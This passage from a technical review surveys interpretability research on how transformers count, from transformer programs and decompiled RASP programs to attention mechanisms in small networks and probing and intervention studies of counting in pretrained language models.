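One way to get readable code is to restrict the network before training. *Learning Transformer Programs* (Friedman, Wettig and Chen, 2023) introduced transformers in which every component corresponds to a few lines of a program. The vector at each position holds named variables, each with its own coordinates. An attention head reads one variable as its query and one as its key, and writes its result to new coordinates, so variables never mix. A learned table gives the one key value that matches each query value. The feed-forward layers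 are lookup tables.

There are two kinds of attention head. A categorical head copies a value from the nearest matching position, and a numerical head sums a number over all matching positions. Every position holds a constant 1, so a numerical head can count matches by summing these 1s. One head can therefore do what selector_width does with an attention layer and a feed-forward layer. Because the head sums instead of averaging, softmax can't remove the count.

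Gradient descent can't choose directly between discrete alternatives, so training starts with a blend of them for each choice. Lowering a temperature parameter during training gradually concentrates each blend on one alternative. After training, Friedman and colleagues keep the most probable alternative for each choice and convert the network to Python.

For small vocabularies, the tokens are fixed one-hot vectors, so the design already provides orthogonal embeddings and attention that sums, which are all *dot* requires for relation-based counting. If such a network counts by comparing tokens, that is only weak evidence that an ordinary transformer would do the same.

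### A program with no label for seven

In *What Accuracy Hides in Learned Transformer Programs*, Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026) trained these networks on nine tasks, with 48 network sizes per task and five random seeds per size. Their histogram task has six symbols, 0 to 5, and sequences of one to seven symbols. The program they selected was correct at every position of every sampled test sequence.

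They then used a solver to search for inputs on which the program fails, and ran the Python code to confirm each hit. On seven copies of the symbol 4, the program returns six at every position. This is the part of the code that counts 4s:

```
elif q_token in {"4"}:
    return k_token == "4"
```

If the current token is a 4, the head selects every position that holds a 4. The next step adds 1 for each selected position, so a sequence with seven 4s correctly gives a count of seven. But the final classifier can only choose among the labels that occurred in its training data, which were one to six, so it cannot output seven.

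The gap in the training data is unsurprising, because only 6 of the 279,936 sequences of length seven consist of a single repeated symbol. Even if all 20,000 examples that Lee and colleagues typically requested had been drawn uniformly from sequences of this length, the expected number of single-symbol sequences would be 0.43.

The extracted rule is relation-based, as *Understanding Counting in Small Transformers* defines the term, because attention compares the tokens and the count ends up in one variable that all the tokens share. But the program has a separate branch for each token instead of a general equality test, and training has to get each branch right separately. The attention layer therefore stores the whole vocabulary, as the feed-forward layer does in inventory-based counting, and a new symbol would need a new branch as well as an embedding.

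### Checking every input

With six symbols and at most seven positions, there are 335,922 possible inputs, few enough to test them all. Lee and colleagues ran every input through a second model of the same size, trained from a different random start. It failed on 42 of them, or about one in 8,000. A test set of 2,000 inputs drawn uniformly from the possible inputs would miss all 42 about 78% of the time.

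The missing label explains only six of the 42 failures, those with seven equal symbols. In the other 36, the most common symbol occurs six times, and the model had a label for six. It correctly answered the other 180 inputs with a highest count of six. Lee and colleagues don't trace the 36 failures, but a shortage of examples is a plausible cause, since only about one in 1,300 sequences of length seven has a highest count of exactly six.

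To fix this, Lee and colleagues retrained the whole model with more examples containing large counts. They constructed 45% of the examples for this purpose. Of these, 60% repeated a single symbol throughout, and in the rest one symbol filled at least half of the sequence. Five models trained this way, each from a different random start, were correct on all 335,922 inputs. This result covers only sequences of up to seven symbols and applies to the networks after their choices have become discrete. Lee and colleagues treat the Python programs as separate objects that need their own checks.

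For one retrained model, they traced how the label "seven" wins on seven copies of 4. The program first counts seven at each position, then adds up these counts over the seven positions to get 49. The classifier multiplies each number by a learned weight for each label:

| Contribution to the score | Label six | Label seven |
|---|---|---|
| Count, 7 | 8.8 | −7.0 |
| Sum of the counts, 49 | 102.8 | 192.6 |
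| Everything else | −57.2 | −117.8 |
| Total | 54.4 | 67.8 |

Without the sum of the counts, label six would have the highest score. The task doesn't require this roundabout computation. Lee and colleagues' hand-written program needs one layer and one numerical head, whereas the trained models have four layers. So a program can be correct on every input and still be more complicated than the algorithm a person would write.

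The same remedy made sorting worse. Adding sequences with large counts at the same rate raised the average number of failures from 11 to 48 out of 19,530 possible inputs. After about 30 exploratory retraining runs with different recipes, only one model sorted every input correctly.

Forcing a model's choices to become discrete can also damage a solution that training has already found. In the double histogram task, where the network must output how many distinct tokens share a count, five models exceeded 99.89% accuracy on complete sequences while their choices were still blends of several options. By the end of training, four had lost accuracy, and one had fallen to 32%.

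Lee and colleagues used the solver to check the successful double-histogram program. The check took about 100 minutes for sequences of six symbols, but for sequences of seven it had not finished after eight hours. They then ran the program on all 279,936 sequences of seven symbols and found no errors, though training had also included sequences of eight.

Readable code also doesn't guarantee a readable algorithm. In frequency ranking, the network lists the distinct symbols from most to least common. For [1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4], the answer should be [4, 3, 1], but one program returns [4, 4, 1]. It correctly counts four 4s, but at the second output position this count lowers the score for answer 3 by 8.6 and the score for answer 4 by only 1.4. That difference is enough to make the program output 4 instead of 3.

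A larger model, retrained on more data with more ties, returns [4, 1, 1], and a correct count again contributes to the error. Each program has 96 learned components and about 2,000 lines of Python. Lee and colleagues explain these errors but don't recover the full ranking algorithm.

### Programs from ordinary transformers

Huang and colleagues convert transformers trained in the usual way. Their networks follow the design of GPT-2, with softmax attention and learned positional embeddings.

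The first step is to rewrite the network as a program in a dialect of RASP. Each route by which token or position information can reach a layer becomes a separate variable. The translation is exact if layer normalization can be replaced by a linear operation, but the program can be far too long to read. A network with one layer and four heads becomes 56 lines, and one with four layers of four heads becomes 16,201,616 lines.

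The second step removes lines from the program, provided its answers stay close to the network's. Where possible, it also replaces the remaining matrices with simple rules, such as "the key equals the query".

Both networks output the most frequent character, and they simplify to the three-line program that uses the histogram directly as output scores. For the running example [A, B, D, D, B, B], the scores for A, B, C and D are proportional to 1/6, 1/2, 0 and 1/3, so the output is B. Fractions are enough here because the character with the largest count also has the largest fraction.

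Huang and colleagues also extracted a program that does use absolute numbers. It comes from an ordinary network, trained with softmax, that reads strings of opening and closing brackets, nested at most four deep, and predicts which symbols may come next. The program averages the BOS token and all the brackets, then measures the difference between the shares of opening and closing brackets in units of the BOS token's share. After two opening brackets and one closing bracket, the shares are 1/2 for opening brackets, 1/4 for closing brackets and 1/4 for BOS. The difference is one BOS share, so the depth is one. Another opening bracket is allowed as long as the difference is less than four BOS shares.

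Huang and colleagues accept a program if its predictions match the network's at every scored position on at least 90% of sampled inputs. They trained the networks on inputs of up to 50 tokens and compared them with the programs on inputs of up to 150. They extracted programs for all eight algorithmic tasks on which some network generalized to longer inputs, and for 9 of 14 formal languages.

Conversion failed for parity and the other tasks on which no network generalized. The length of the test inputs partly explains such failures. Huang and colleagues examined six networks that were nearly perfect on short inputs but poor on long ones, and three of them could be converted when the networks were compared with programs only on short inputs.

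On the most-frequent-character task, all ten networks with the same design but different random seeds could be converted to programs. Pruning left seven different computation graphs, but they all reduced to the same program. This is good evidence that the histogram is a common solution. It doesn't rule out additional mechanisms in individual networks, because the procedure searches for the shortest program and allows it to disagree with the network on up to 10% of inputs. None of the tasks requires outputting the number of occurrences, so the study doesn't show what a decompiled histogram network would look like.

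### Counting inside marked regions

Golkar, Bietti and colleagues (2024) also found the marker trick, by examining attention weights directly. In *Contextual Counting*, they trained networks to count the 1s inside each region marked by square brackets. In 0 [ 1 0 1 ] 1 [ 0 1 ], for example, the counts are two and one, and the 1 between the regions is ignored. Their training sequences had 512 symbols and four regions.

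The networks have an encoder, which processes the sequence, and a decoder, which receives the number of a region and outputs a probability for each possible count. The encoder and decoder each have one layer with one attention head. The best network has a causal mask, a BOS token and no positional encoding, and gets close to 100% of the counts right.

In its encoder, each 1 attends only to the brackets before it. A 1 inside region r has r opening brackets and r − 1 closing ones before it, so equal attention gives the opening brackets a share of r/(2r − 1). This is 1 in the first region, 2/3 in the second, 3/5 in the third and 4/7 in the fourth. Between regions the share is always 1/2. The share therefore identifies each 1's region, even though the network has no explicit position information.

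The decoder then attends to the 1s with the right tag and to the BOS token. As in the constructions with a BOS token, the count determines how attention divides between the two. Golkar and colleagues expressed this as a formula with one term for the 1s and one for the BOS token, and its probabilities closely match the network's. The predicted distribution gets wider as the count grows, which fits the shrinking differences between the BOS weights for neighbouring counts.

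Golkar and colleagues call the BOS token a "bias term", and networks that use other tokens as the bias term fail in predictable ways. The best network without a BOS token uses the closing brackets. Training sequences always had four, so the network still works on shorter sequences but fails when there are only three regions. If all attended tokens have equal scores, four closing brackets and k matching tokens give the brackets 4/(4 + k) of the attention. With three brackets, a count of 9 gives the same share as a count of 12 did in training.

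Another network uses the 0s, which make up roughly half of the sequence. It handles three regions but fails on sequences of 300 symbols. Adding a BOS token doesn't guarantee a better solution. The best network with a feed-forward layer in its decoder ignored the token and used the closing brackets.

The causal mask is essential to the tagging. Without a mask or positional encoding, the network has no information about which brackets came first, so this decoder gives the same answer for any order of the symbols. Absolute positional embeddings could in principle replace the mask, but a table of scores that is 1 for earlier positions and 0 for later ones has full rank, so reproducing it exactly takes as many dimensions as there are positions. All the networks without a causal mask did very poorly.

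Among the causal networks, the most accurate had no positional encoding, but many networks of this type failed to learn a good solution. Networks with rotary encoding learned one more often. In Chang and Bisk's experiments, rotary encoding was the worst choice for selective counting, which also requires attention to ignore distance. The best rotary networks here avoided this problem by mainly using the coordinates that rotate most slowly, so their attention scores hardly depended on position. Networks with learned absolute positions gave extra attention to arbitrary places in the sequence and estimated the counts less accurately.

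### Do heads divide the work?

Golkar and colleagues used one head per layer, so their networks could not divide counting among several heads. Zsámboki, Fraknói and colleagues (2025), in *Do Attention Heads Compete or Cooperate during Counting?*, trained a network with one attention layer of 16 heads, an embedding dimension of 32 and no feed-forward layer. The network must decide whether a string contains more 1s than 0s, ignoring any 2s, and then output one of two answer tokens followed by an end-of-sequence token.

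To find out what each head had learned, the researchers fitted a linear classifier to its output alone. For about half the heads, this classifier answered more than 98% of the test strings correctly. For about 40% of the heads, it did no better than a coin flip.

The attention weights explain the difference. Successful heads give 0s and 1s about equal attention and give 2s less than a tenth as much. If each 0 gets r times the attention of a 1, and n₀ and n₁ are their numbers, the share of the 0s (ignoring all other tokens) is

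r·n₀/(r·n₀ + n₁)

When a string has equal numbers of each digit, this share is r/(r + 1), regardless of the string's length. So for any r, a single threshold separates the two answers, but an extreme r pushes all the shares close together. In one failed head, r was about 4,900. For test strings with between 151 and 200 of each digit, its shares would lie between 0.9997 and 0.9999, compared with 0.43 to 0.57 at r = 1.

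Zsámboki and colleagues confirmed this by changing the attention weights by hand. When they removed attention to the 2s and set r anywhere between 0.1 and 10, a linear classifier on any head was nearly perfect. The heads are therefore mostly redundant, and whether a head succeeds depends mainly on its attention weights.

The network's own output layer reached 100% accuracy only with all 16 heads. With all but one head set to zero, accuracy was almost always 50%. Each head's contribution also strongly favours one of the two answers regardless of the input, and these preferences cancel only when all the heads are present, so the drop in accuracy doesn't necessarily mean that the heads divide the work. The researchers trace the preferences to the second part of the task, which is to end the sequence after the answer.

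Setting a head to zero removes both its information and its constant preference. Replacing its output with its average would be a better test because it would remove only the information. The researchers did use a measure that ignores constant preferences, and groups of three or four heads already come close to perfect on it.

A single head with one-dimensional embeddings can solve this task, so dividing it among heads has little benefit. But training rarely finds such small solutions. None of 650 single-head networks with d = 1 learned a perfect head, compared with 17 of 100 at d = 32. Training heads together doesn't help either, since at d = 2 perfect heads were 8.5 times as common in single-head networks as in 64-head networks.

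The result may not extend to harder counting tasks. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) reports that many heads in Haiku, a pretrained language model, jointly compute a character count.

### Which errors each method can catch

The missing label for seven is useful for comparing these methods. Exhaustive checking would certainly find it. A decompiled program could easily miss it, because the 42 failures make up 0.0125% of the inputs and the procedure allows disagreement on 10%. Testing the heads would miss it too, since the attention layer counts correctly and the error is in the output layer.

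Exhaustive checking can't identify a mechanism, because a table of 335,922 memorized answers would also pass. The extracted Python shows the mechanism exactly, but only for networks that had to be convertible to Python. Huang and colleagues' programs are better evidence about ordinary transformers, because those networks could have learned something else and the pruning tests which parts affect the output.

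Zsámboki and colleagues object that the first version of Behrens and colleagues' paper did not prove that trained networks run the algorithms it proposed. The tests with artificial mixed tokens partly address this objection, but they cover only three networks and a few tokens.

Exhaustive checking could make those results stronger. There are roughly 10¹⁵ sequences for T = 32 and L = 10, too many to run, but the attention networks of Behrens and colleagues ignore order, so testing one ordering of each collection of tokens is enough. That leaves about 1.1 billion inputs, which one GPU can process for networks of this size. The shortcut doesn't work for the *lin* variants, whose mixing matrix treats positions differently. Any failures would also help identify the mechanism. Failures of a lookup table should cluster around particular tokens, whereas an error in a shared counting direction should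 affect the same count for many tokens.

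## Evidence from pretrained language models

Pretrained language models have many layers, a causal mask and position information, and they learned to predict text rather than to count. The counting mechanisms found in small networks are therefore only hypotheses about how these models count.

In the first small tests, Behrens and colleagues tried Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on lists of ten items. Yehudai and colleagues tested four models with 2 to 4 billion parameters on arrays of 5 to 30 numbers, which contained only 2 to 8 distinct tokens. Models of that size have more than a thousand embedding dimensions, so the embeddings of eight tokens can easily be orthogonal. Errors on these arrays are therefore not enough by themselves to confirm that crowded embeddings cause miscounting.

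### How far leading models count

Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, measured how far 205 language models can count without tools. They gave each model a sequence such as "a, a, a, a" and asked for the number of a's, lengthening the sequence one item at a time. They defined a model's counting capacity as the length up to which its answer is exactly right more often than not. The median capacity was 50 items and the highest was 627.

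For ten models, they scanned the region around the limit five more times. Seven of them are:

| Model | Counting capacity | Range over five rescans |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 352 | 348–370 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 320 | 370–424 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 317 | 328–341 |
| GPT-5.4 | 208 | 209–216 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 179 | 159–179 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96 | 96–114 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 92 | 89–100 |

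Newer models don't always count further. The drop from Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5 is much larger than the 20 to 30% error a single scan can have.

The table includes no models from the newest generation, for which the most recent figures come from counting objects in images. In Roboflow's *Object Counting Benchmark* (2026), updated in November, Claude Fable 5.2 scores 92.8% at high reasoning effort and Gemini 4 Neon 92.3% at low effort. On images of dots, *Give the Model a Finger* (2026) reports a counting range of about 150 for Gemini 3.7 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 6 for the much smaller Qwen3-VL-8B.

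In Dai and Fan's text task, accuracy typically falls from above 80% to below 20% as the count rises by a tenth of the model's capacity. Crowded embeddings can't explain this, because the sequence contains only one kind of item and one delimiter. Numerical precision alone is also unlikely to explain it, because the capacity depends heavily on the format. One frontier model counts to 89 when the a's are separated by commas, but only to 19 when they are separated by section signs.

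Past its limit, Gemini 3.7 Flash made 47 errors in one test, and 32 were exactly 100 too low. A count stored as a single magnitude, as in relation-based counting, would more likely be off by small amounts than by exactly 100. However, this model writes out its reasoning before it answers, so the mistake could occur in that written reasoning.

### Counts that a probe can read

A linear probe predicts a quantity from a weighted sum of the numbers in a model's internal state, with the weights fitted to examples. Three studies from 2026 found that such probes can recover the correct count from models that answer wrongly.

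In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, Venkatesh (2026) asked two Llama 3.2 and three Qwen2.5 models how often "apple" appears in a list of ten apples separated by spaces. Three of the five models wrongly answered 8 or 14. Yet in Llama 3.2 1B, a probe on the last token explained over 99% of the variance in the count at every layer after the embedding.

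This evidence is weaker than it seems because Venkatesh fitted the probe on 13 prompts that differ only in the number of repetitions. Each extra apple moves the last token one position later, so a probe that measured prompt length would do just as well.

*List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues, 2026) tested seven larger models on lists of 3 to 15 items. When a model gave a wrong answer for a list of common words, a probe still found the correct count 85 to 96% of the time. Prompt length could also explain this result, because longer lists of common words use more tokens.

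Passage length doesn't explain the results of Garcia (2026), in *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*. Garcia asked models how many cats a passage mentions, and varied the passage's length and the number of other animals in it. For counts from 1 to 9, a probe on Qwen3-8B was right 98.7% of the time, but the model ranked the correct digit above the other eight in only 13.7% of cases. Dai and Fan also separated count from sequence length, and could read the two along nearly orthogonal directions in six open-weight models.

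These models therefore contain information about the count, but a probe can't show that they use it. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, demonstrate the difference in a vision transformer they fine-tuned to count shapes. In the final layers, a probe could read the count with over 90% accuracy from the image patches containing objects, but replacing those patches' states with states from another image didn't change the answer. In the middle layers, the probe did poorly, but replacing the states did change the answer.

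Dai and Fan found a similar mismatch in language models. They moved the state at the last token of the prompt along the direction in which they could read the count, and the answer stayed the same at essentially every place they tried, in all six models. When they replaced the whole final-layer state with one from another prompt, the model produced the first token of that prompt's answer, even if they restored the readable coordinate to its original value. The readable count at the last token therefore does not determine the answer, at least in these models.

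### Why the answer is wrong

Venkatesh attributes the error to a feed-forward layer near the end of the network. He applied the model's output layer to intermediate states and recorded which number scored highest. In Llama 3.2 1B, the highest-scoring number changes from 12 to 8 in the feed-forward part of layer 14.

Before that layer, the leading number is 12 for every list of 8 to 15 apples. By this measure, the layer replaces one wrong answer with another, although the paper describes it as overwriting a correct count. Setting the layer's output to zero never corrected a wrong answer, and for eight apples it changed the correct answer to 7.

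The causal evidence is stronger in Llama 3.2 3B. Replacing the output of a late feed-forward layer with its average over lists of different words gave the right answer for 8, 9 and 11 apples and an answer one too high for 10 and 12, so that layer contributes to the error. The error also depends on the format, because the model counts ten apples correctly when commas, line breaks or vertical bars separate them.

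*Count Me If You Can* likewise reports that suppressing late feed-forward layers improves accuracy on high counts by up to 20%. It finds that the average internal states for neighbouring high counts are three to six times closer together than those for low counts, so a small disturbance can turn one high count into another. The attention weight of a BOS token in a small network would produce the same kind of compression, but nobody has shown that it causes the compression here.

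Garcia's explanation is that the model has the count but stores it in a direction that doesn't affect the scores of the digits. A language model's output layer has one vector for each token in the vocabulary, and a token's score is the dot product of that vector with the final state. Garcia found that the direction in which a probe reads the count is nearly orthogonal to the output vectors for the digits. The cosine similarity is at most 0.032 in absolute value, which is about what a random direction would give.

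Two experiments test the idea on Qwen3-8B. In the first, Garcia retrained only the output vectors for the digits 1 to 9. Accuracy rose from 13.7% to 60.7% when the model could choose only among these digits, but it was zero when the model generated text freely. In the second, Garcia trained small corrections to the attention layers' query and value matrices, which raised accuracy in free generation from 7.2% to 83.1%.

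The first experiment adds little to the probe results, since retraining nine output vectors on counting examples amounts to fitting another linear probe. The second is evidence against the simplest version of the explanation. After the attention layers had learned to count, the count direction in the early layer where Garcia reads it was still nearly orthogonal to the digit vectors (a mean cosine of 0.007, compared with 0.009 before). A model can therefore count well despite this near-orthogonality, because later layers can translate the count direction. Training on counting examples may also have taught the model something new instead of enabling it to output a count it already had.

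Format probably explains part of the failure. The unmodified model's free-generation accuracy ranged from 0.1% to 38.8%, depending on the prompt and on how many tokens it could generate.

Ait Hou and colleagues argue against looking for a single cause. They gave all seven models the same 1,300 prompts and found different kinds of errors:

- Qwen2.5 32B was right on every list of ten common words but on only 5% of lists of eleven, where it tended to answer 12.
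- Gemma 2 27B also tended to replace odd numbers with even ones.
- Llama 3.1 70B almost always erred on the low side.
- OLMo 2 32B gave a few mid-sized numbers far too often.

All seven models did better on random strings than on common words, even though the strings split into about four times as many tokens, so splitting items into many tokens was not the problem.

An intervention that works on one model may not work on another that makes the same error. Multiplying the output of a late feed-forward layer by −0.5 corrected about 20% of the errors on odd-length lists in Qwen2.5 32B and 25% in Qwen2.5 14B, but only 5.5% in Gemma 2 27B. The Qwen results are causal evidence that the layer contributes to those models' errors. Across all lists, however, the change broke more answers (182) than it fixed (84).

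Ait Hou and colleagues trained a probe on lists of 3 to 10 items, and it predicted about 10 for every longer list. A counting direction like the one in a small *dot* network would continue in a straight line for longer lists, so the language models they probed seem to represent counts differently.

### A running counter

*Understanding Counting Mechanisms in Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Hasani, Izadi and colleagues, 2025; CVPR 2026) provides the best causal evidence on where the count comes from. It tests whether a model adds up all the items at the end or keeps a running total. The main experiments use Qwen2.5 7B and its vision-language counterpart, Qwen2.5-VL 7B.

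In one experiment, the internal state of one item in a list was inserted into a short prompt that asks for a count, in place of the item there. The model's answer showed which number the state carried. With lists of identical items, the third item's state produced the answer 3 and the fifth's produced 5, both with a probability of about 1. The ninth item's state produced 9 with a probability of 0.84. Setting the last item's state to zero reduced the probability of the correct total by 0.95 on average, so the last item seems to store the total.

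These results don't distinguish a running counter from a model that separately counts the preceding items at each item, but another experiment does. The researchers replaced the states of the first k items in one list with those of the last k items in another, then checked the next item. If the other list has seven items and k is three, a model that counted the preceding items separately would represent the fourth item as number 4. Instead, the fourth item's state encodes 8, because the model continues from the total stored in the states of the preceding items.

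Dai and Fan did a similar experiment on longer lists. They replaced the states of the last 8 to 12 items with those from another sequence, then let the list continue. The model's final answer continued exactly from the other sequence's count in 10 of 13 cases (77%) for gpt-oss-20b, 9 of 20 (45%) for Gemma 4 26B and 7 of 18 (39%) for gpt-oss-120b. Control replacements that left the count unchanged had no effect. The inserted states therefore carry a count that the model uses, though the transfer often fails.

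The one-layer networks of Behrens and colleagues can't count this way because they have no order to follow and no later layer to read a stored total. Every position has to compute its count from the whole sequence at once.

How the counter increments is unclear. Hasani and colleagues observe that small counts become distinguishable in early layers and larger ones only in deeper layers, and conclude that a model's depth limits how far it can count. But if every item needed its own layer, counting to 300 would take 300 layers, probably far more than these models have. The counter must therefore handle many items in parallel or use position information as a shortcut. Hasani and colleagues find that models do rely on separators such as commas.

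The counter is less orderly in images. The last object usually carries the total, but neighbouring objects contribute too, and in larger images the background carries more information about the count than the objects do. Hasani and colleagues attribute the difference to the image encoder, which has no causal mask and can combine information from the whole image before the language model receives it. *Counting Circuits* (2026) divides the attention heads involved in visual counting into four groups, which locate objects, pass information from image to text, add up the count, and detect whether objects are present or difficult to count.

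### Do these models compare tokens?

Testing whether a model compares tokens requires a mixed list, because in a list of identical items the number of items is also the answer. Venkatesh replaced one of the ten apples with "banana" and asked how many apples there were. With spaces between the words, all five models gave wrong answers. Qwen2.5 3B, which had counted ten apples correctly, still answered 10.

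Relation-based counting would have left out the banana. In 10 of 36 layers, the banana received two to four times as much attention as the average apple, but the model's answer did not reflect this difference. The evidence comes from behaviour and attention patterns, and it covers only one position of the banana in detail. With a single banana at some later positions, the model's answer did change.

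Dai and Fan also found that mixed sequences are harder. When the target item appeared among distractors, the accuracy of the six open-weight models without reasoning fell to between 10% and 48%, at counts they handle well in uniform sequences. The running counter described by Hasani and colleagues also weakens in mixed lists. If all the items are different and the question asks for the total, the sixth item's state produces the answer 6 with a probability of only 0.26.

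Pretrained models can use attention to select items by content when the items are scattered through a long text. In *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026) hid records about cities in long passages and asked models how many there were. When Qwen3-8B and Gemma 4 E4B answered directly, some attention heads at the answer position spread their attention over most of the records. Disabling these heads changed the answer by 54.5% of the true count in Qwen and 24.7% in Gemma, compared with 4.0% and 6.0% for random heads in the same layers.

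As in relation-based counting, attention picks out the relevant items and combines them, but here the heads match records to a question rather than copies of a token to each other. The records' states also carry an imprecise running count. In passages with one to ten records, a simple classifier could tell a record's place in the order from its state only 46% of the time in Qwen and 40% in Gemma. The answer could come from these counts or from the total attention on the records, and the experiments don't distinguish between the two.

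Neither Hasani and colleagues nor Shan and colleagues report anything like the lookup table in inventory-based counting, which has a separate detector for each token. Both groups tracked where the count is stored and moved, so their experiments wouldn't necessarily reveal such a table.

### What written reasoning changes

Many models can write out their reasoning before they answer, which helps with some counting tasks but not others. Dai and Fan compared 77 models with reasoning switched on and off. The median change in counting capacity was zero, although reasoning used a median of 224 times as many tokens. But among the six open-weight models, reasoning raised capacity by 64% in one and 113% in another, and lowered it by 40% in a third.

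Shan and colleagues tested 12 models or pairs of related models on passages of 1,000 to 20,000 tokens with 1 to 20 records. Reasoning improved average accuracy by 28 to 63 percentage points. Without reasoning, median accuracy in the shortest passages fell from 100% with three records to 30% with ten and 0% with twenty.

The difference between the tasks probably explains the conflict. The records name different cities, so a model can list them one by one and find its place again. A string of identical a's has nothing to mark the model's place. The model could number the a's as it copied them, but it would still have to know when to stop. When Dai and Fan asked two models just to copy the sequence, the models' copies were exact only up to a few hundred items.

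Results on lists of distinct words fit this explanation. Ait Hou and colleagues prompted three models, including Qwen2.5 32B, to write out the items before giving the count. All three reached about 97% accuracy or more, and Qwen's errors on odd-length lists disappeared.

Shan and colleagues also investigated how reasoning helps. While the model writes its list, certain attention heads attend to the next record in the passage. Disabling them increased how often the model failed to list that record by 60 percentage points in Qwen3-8B and 80 in Gemma 4 E4B, compared with 10 and 6.7 for random heads. The model then draws its final answer from the written list. Erasing the internal states of the original records left Qwen's accuracy at 97%, while erasing those of the list reduced it to 1%.

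Shan and colleagues argue that the model also keeps an internal counter as it writes. They tested this on unnumbered lists by replacing the model's state at one item with its state at the next. In 24 of 30 trials with Qwen and 21 of 30 with Gemma, the model skipped ahead and continued from the later item. But as they acknowledge, the transplanted state contains the item itself as well as any count, so a model that used the item to find the next one, without counting, would behave the same way.

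Two small transformers, each with four layers of eight heads, were trained from scratch to count three target characters in a window of 256 shuffled characters. The one that learned to list the matching characters before answering reached 95% accuracy. The one that had to answer directly reached 21%, and heads in its first layer spread their attention over all the matches.
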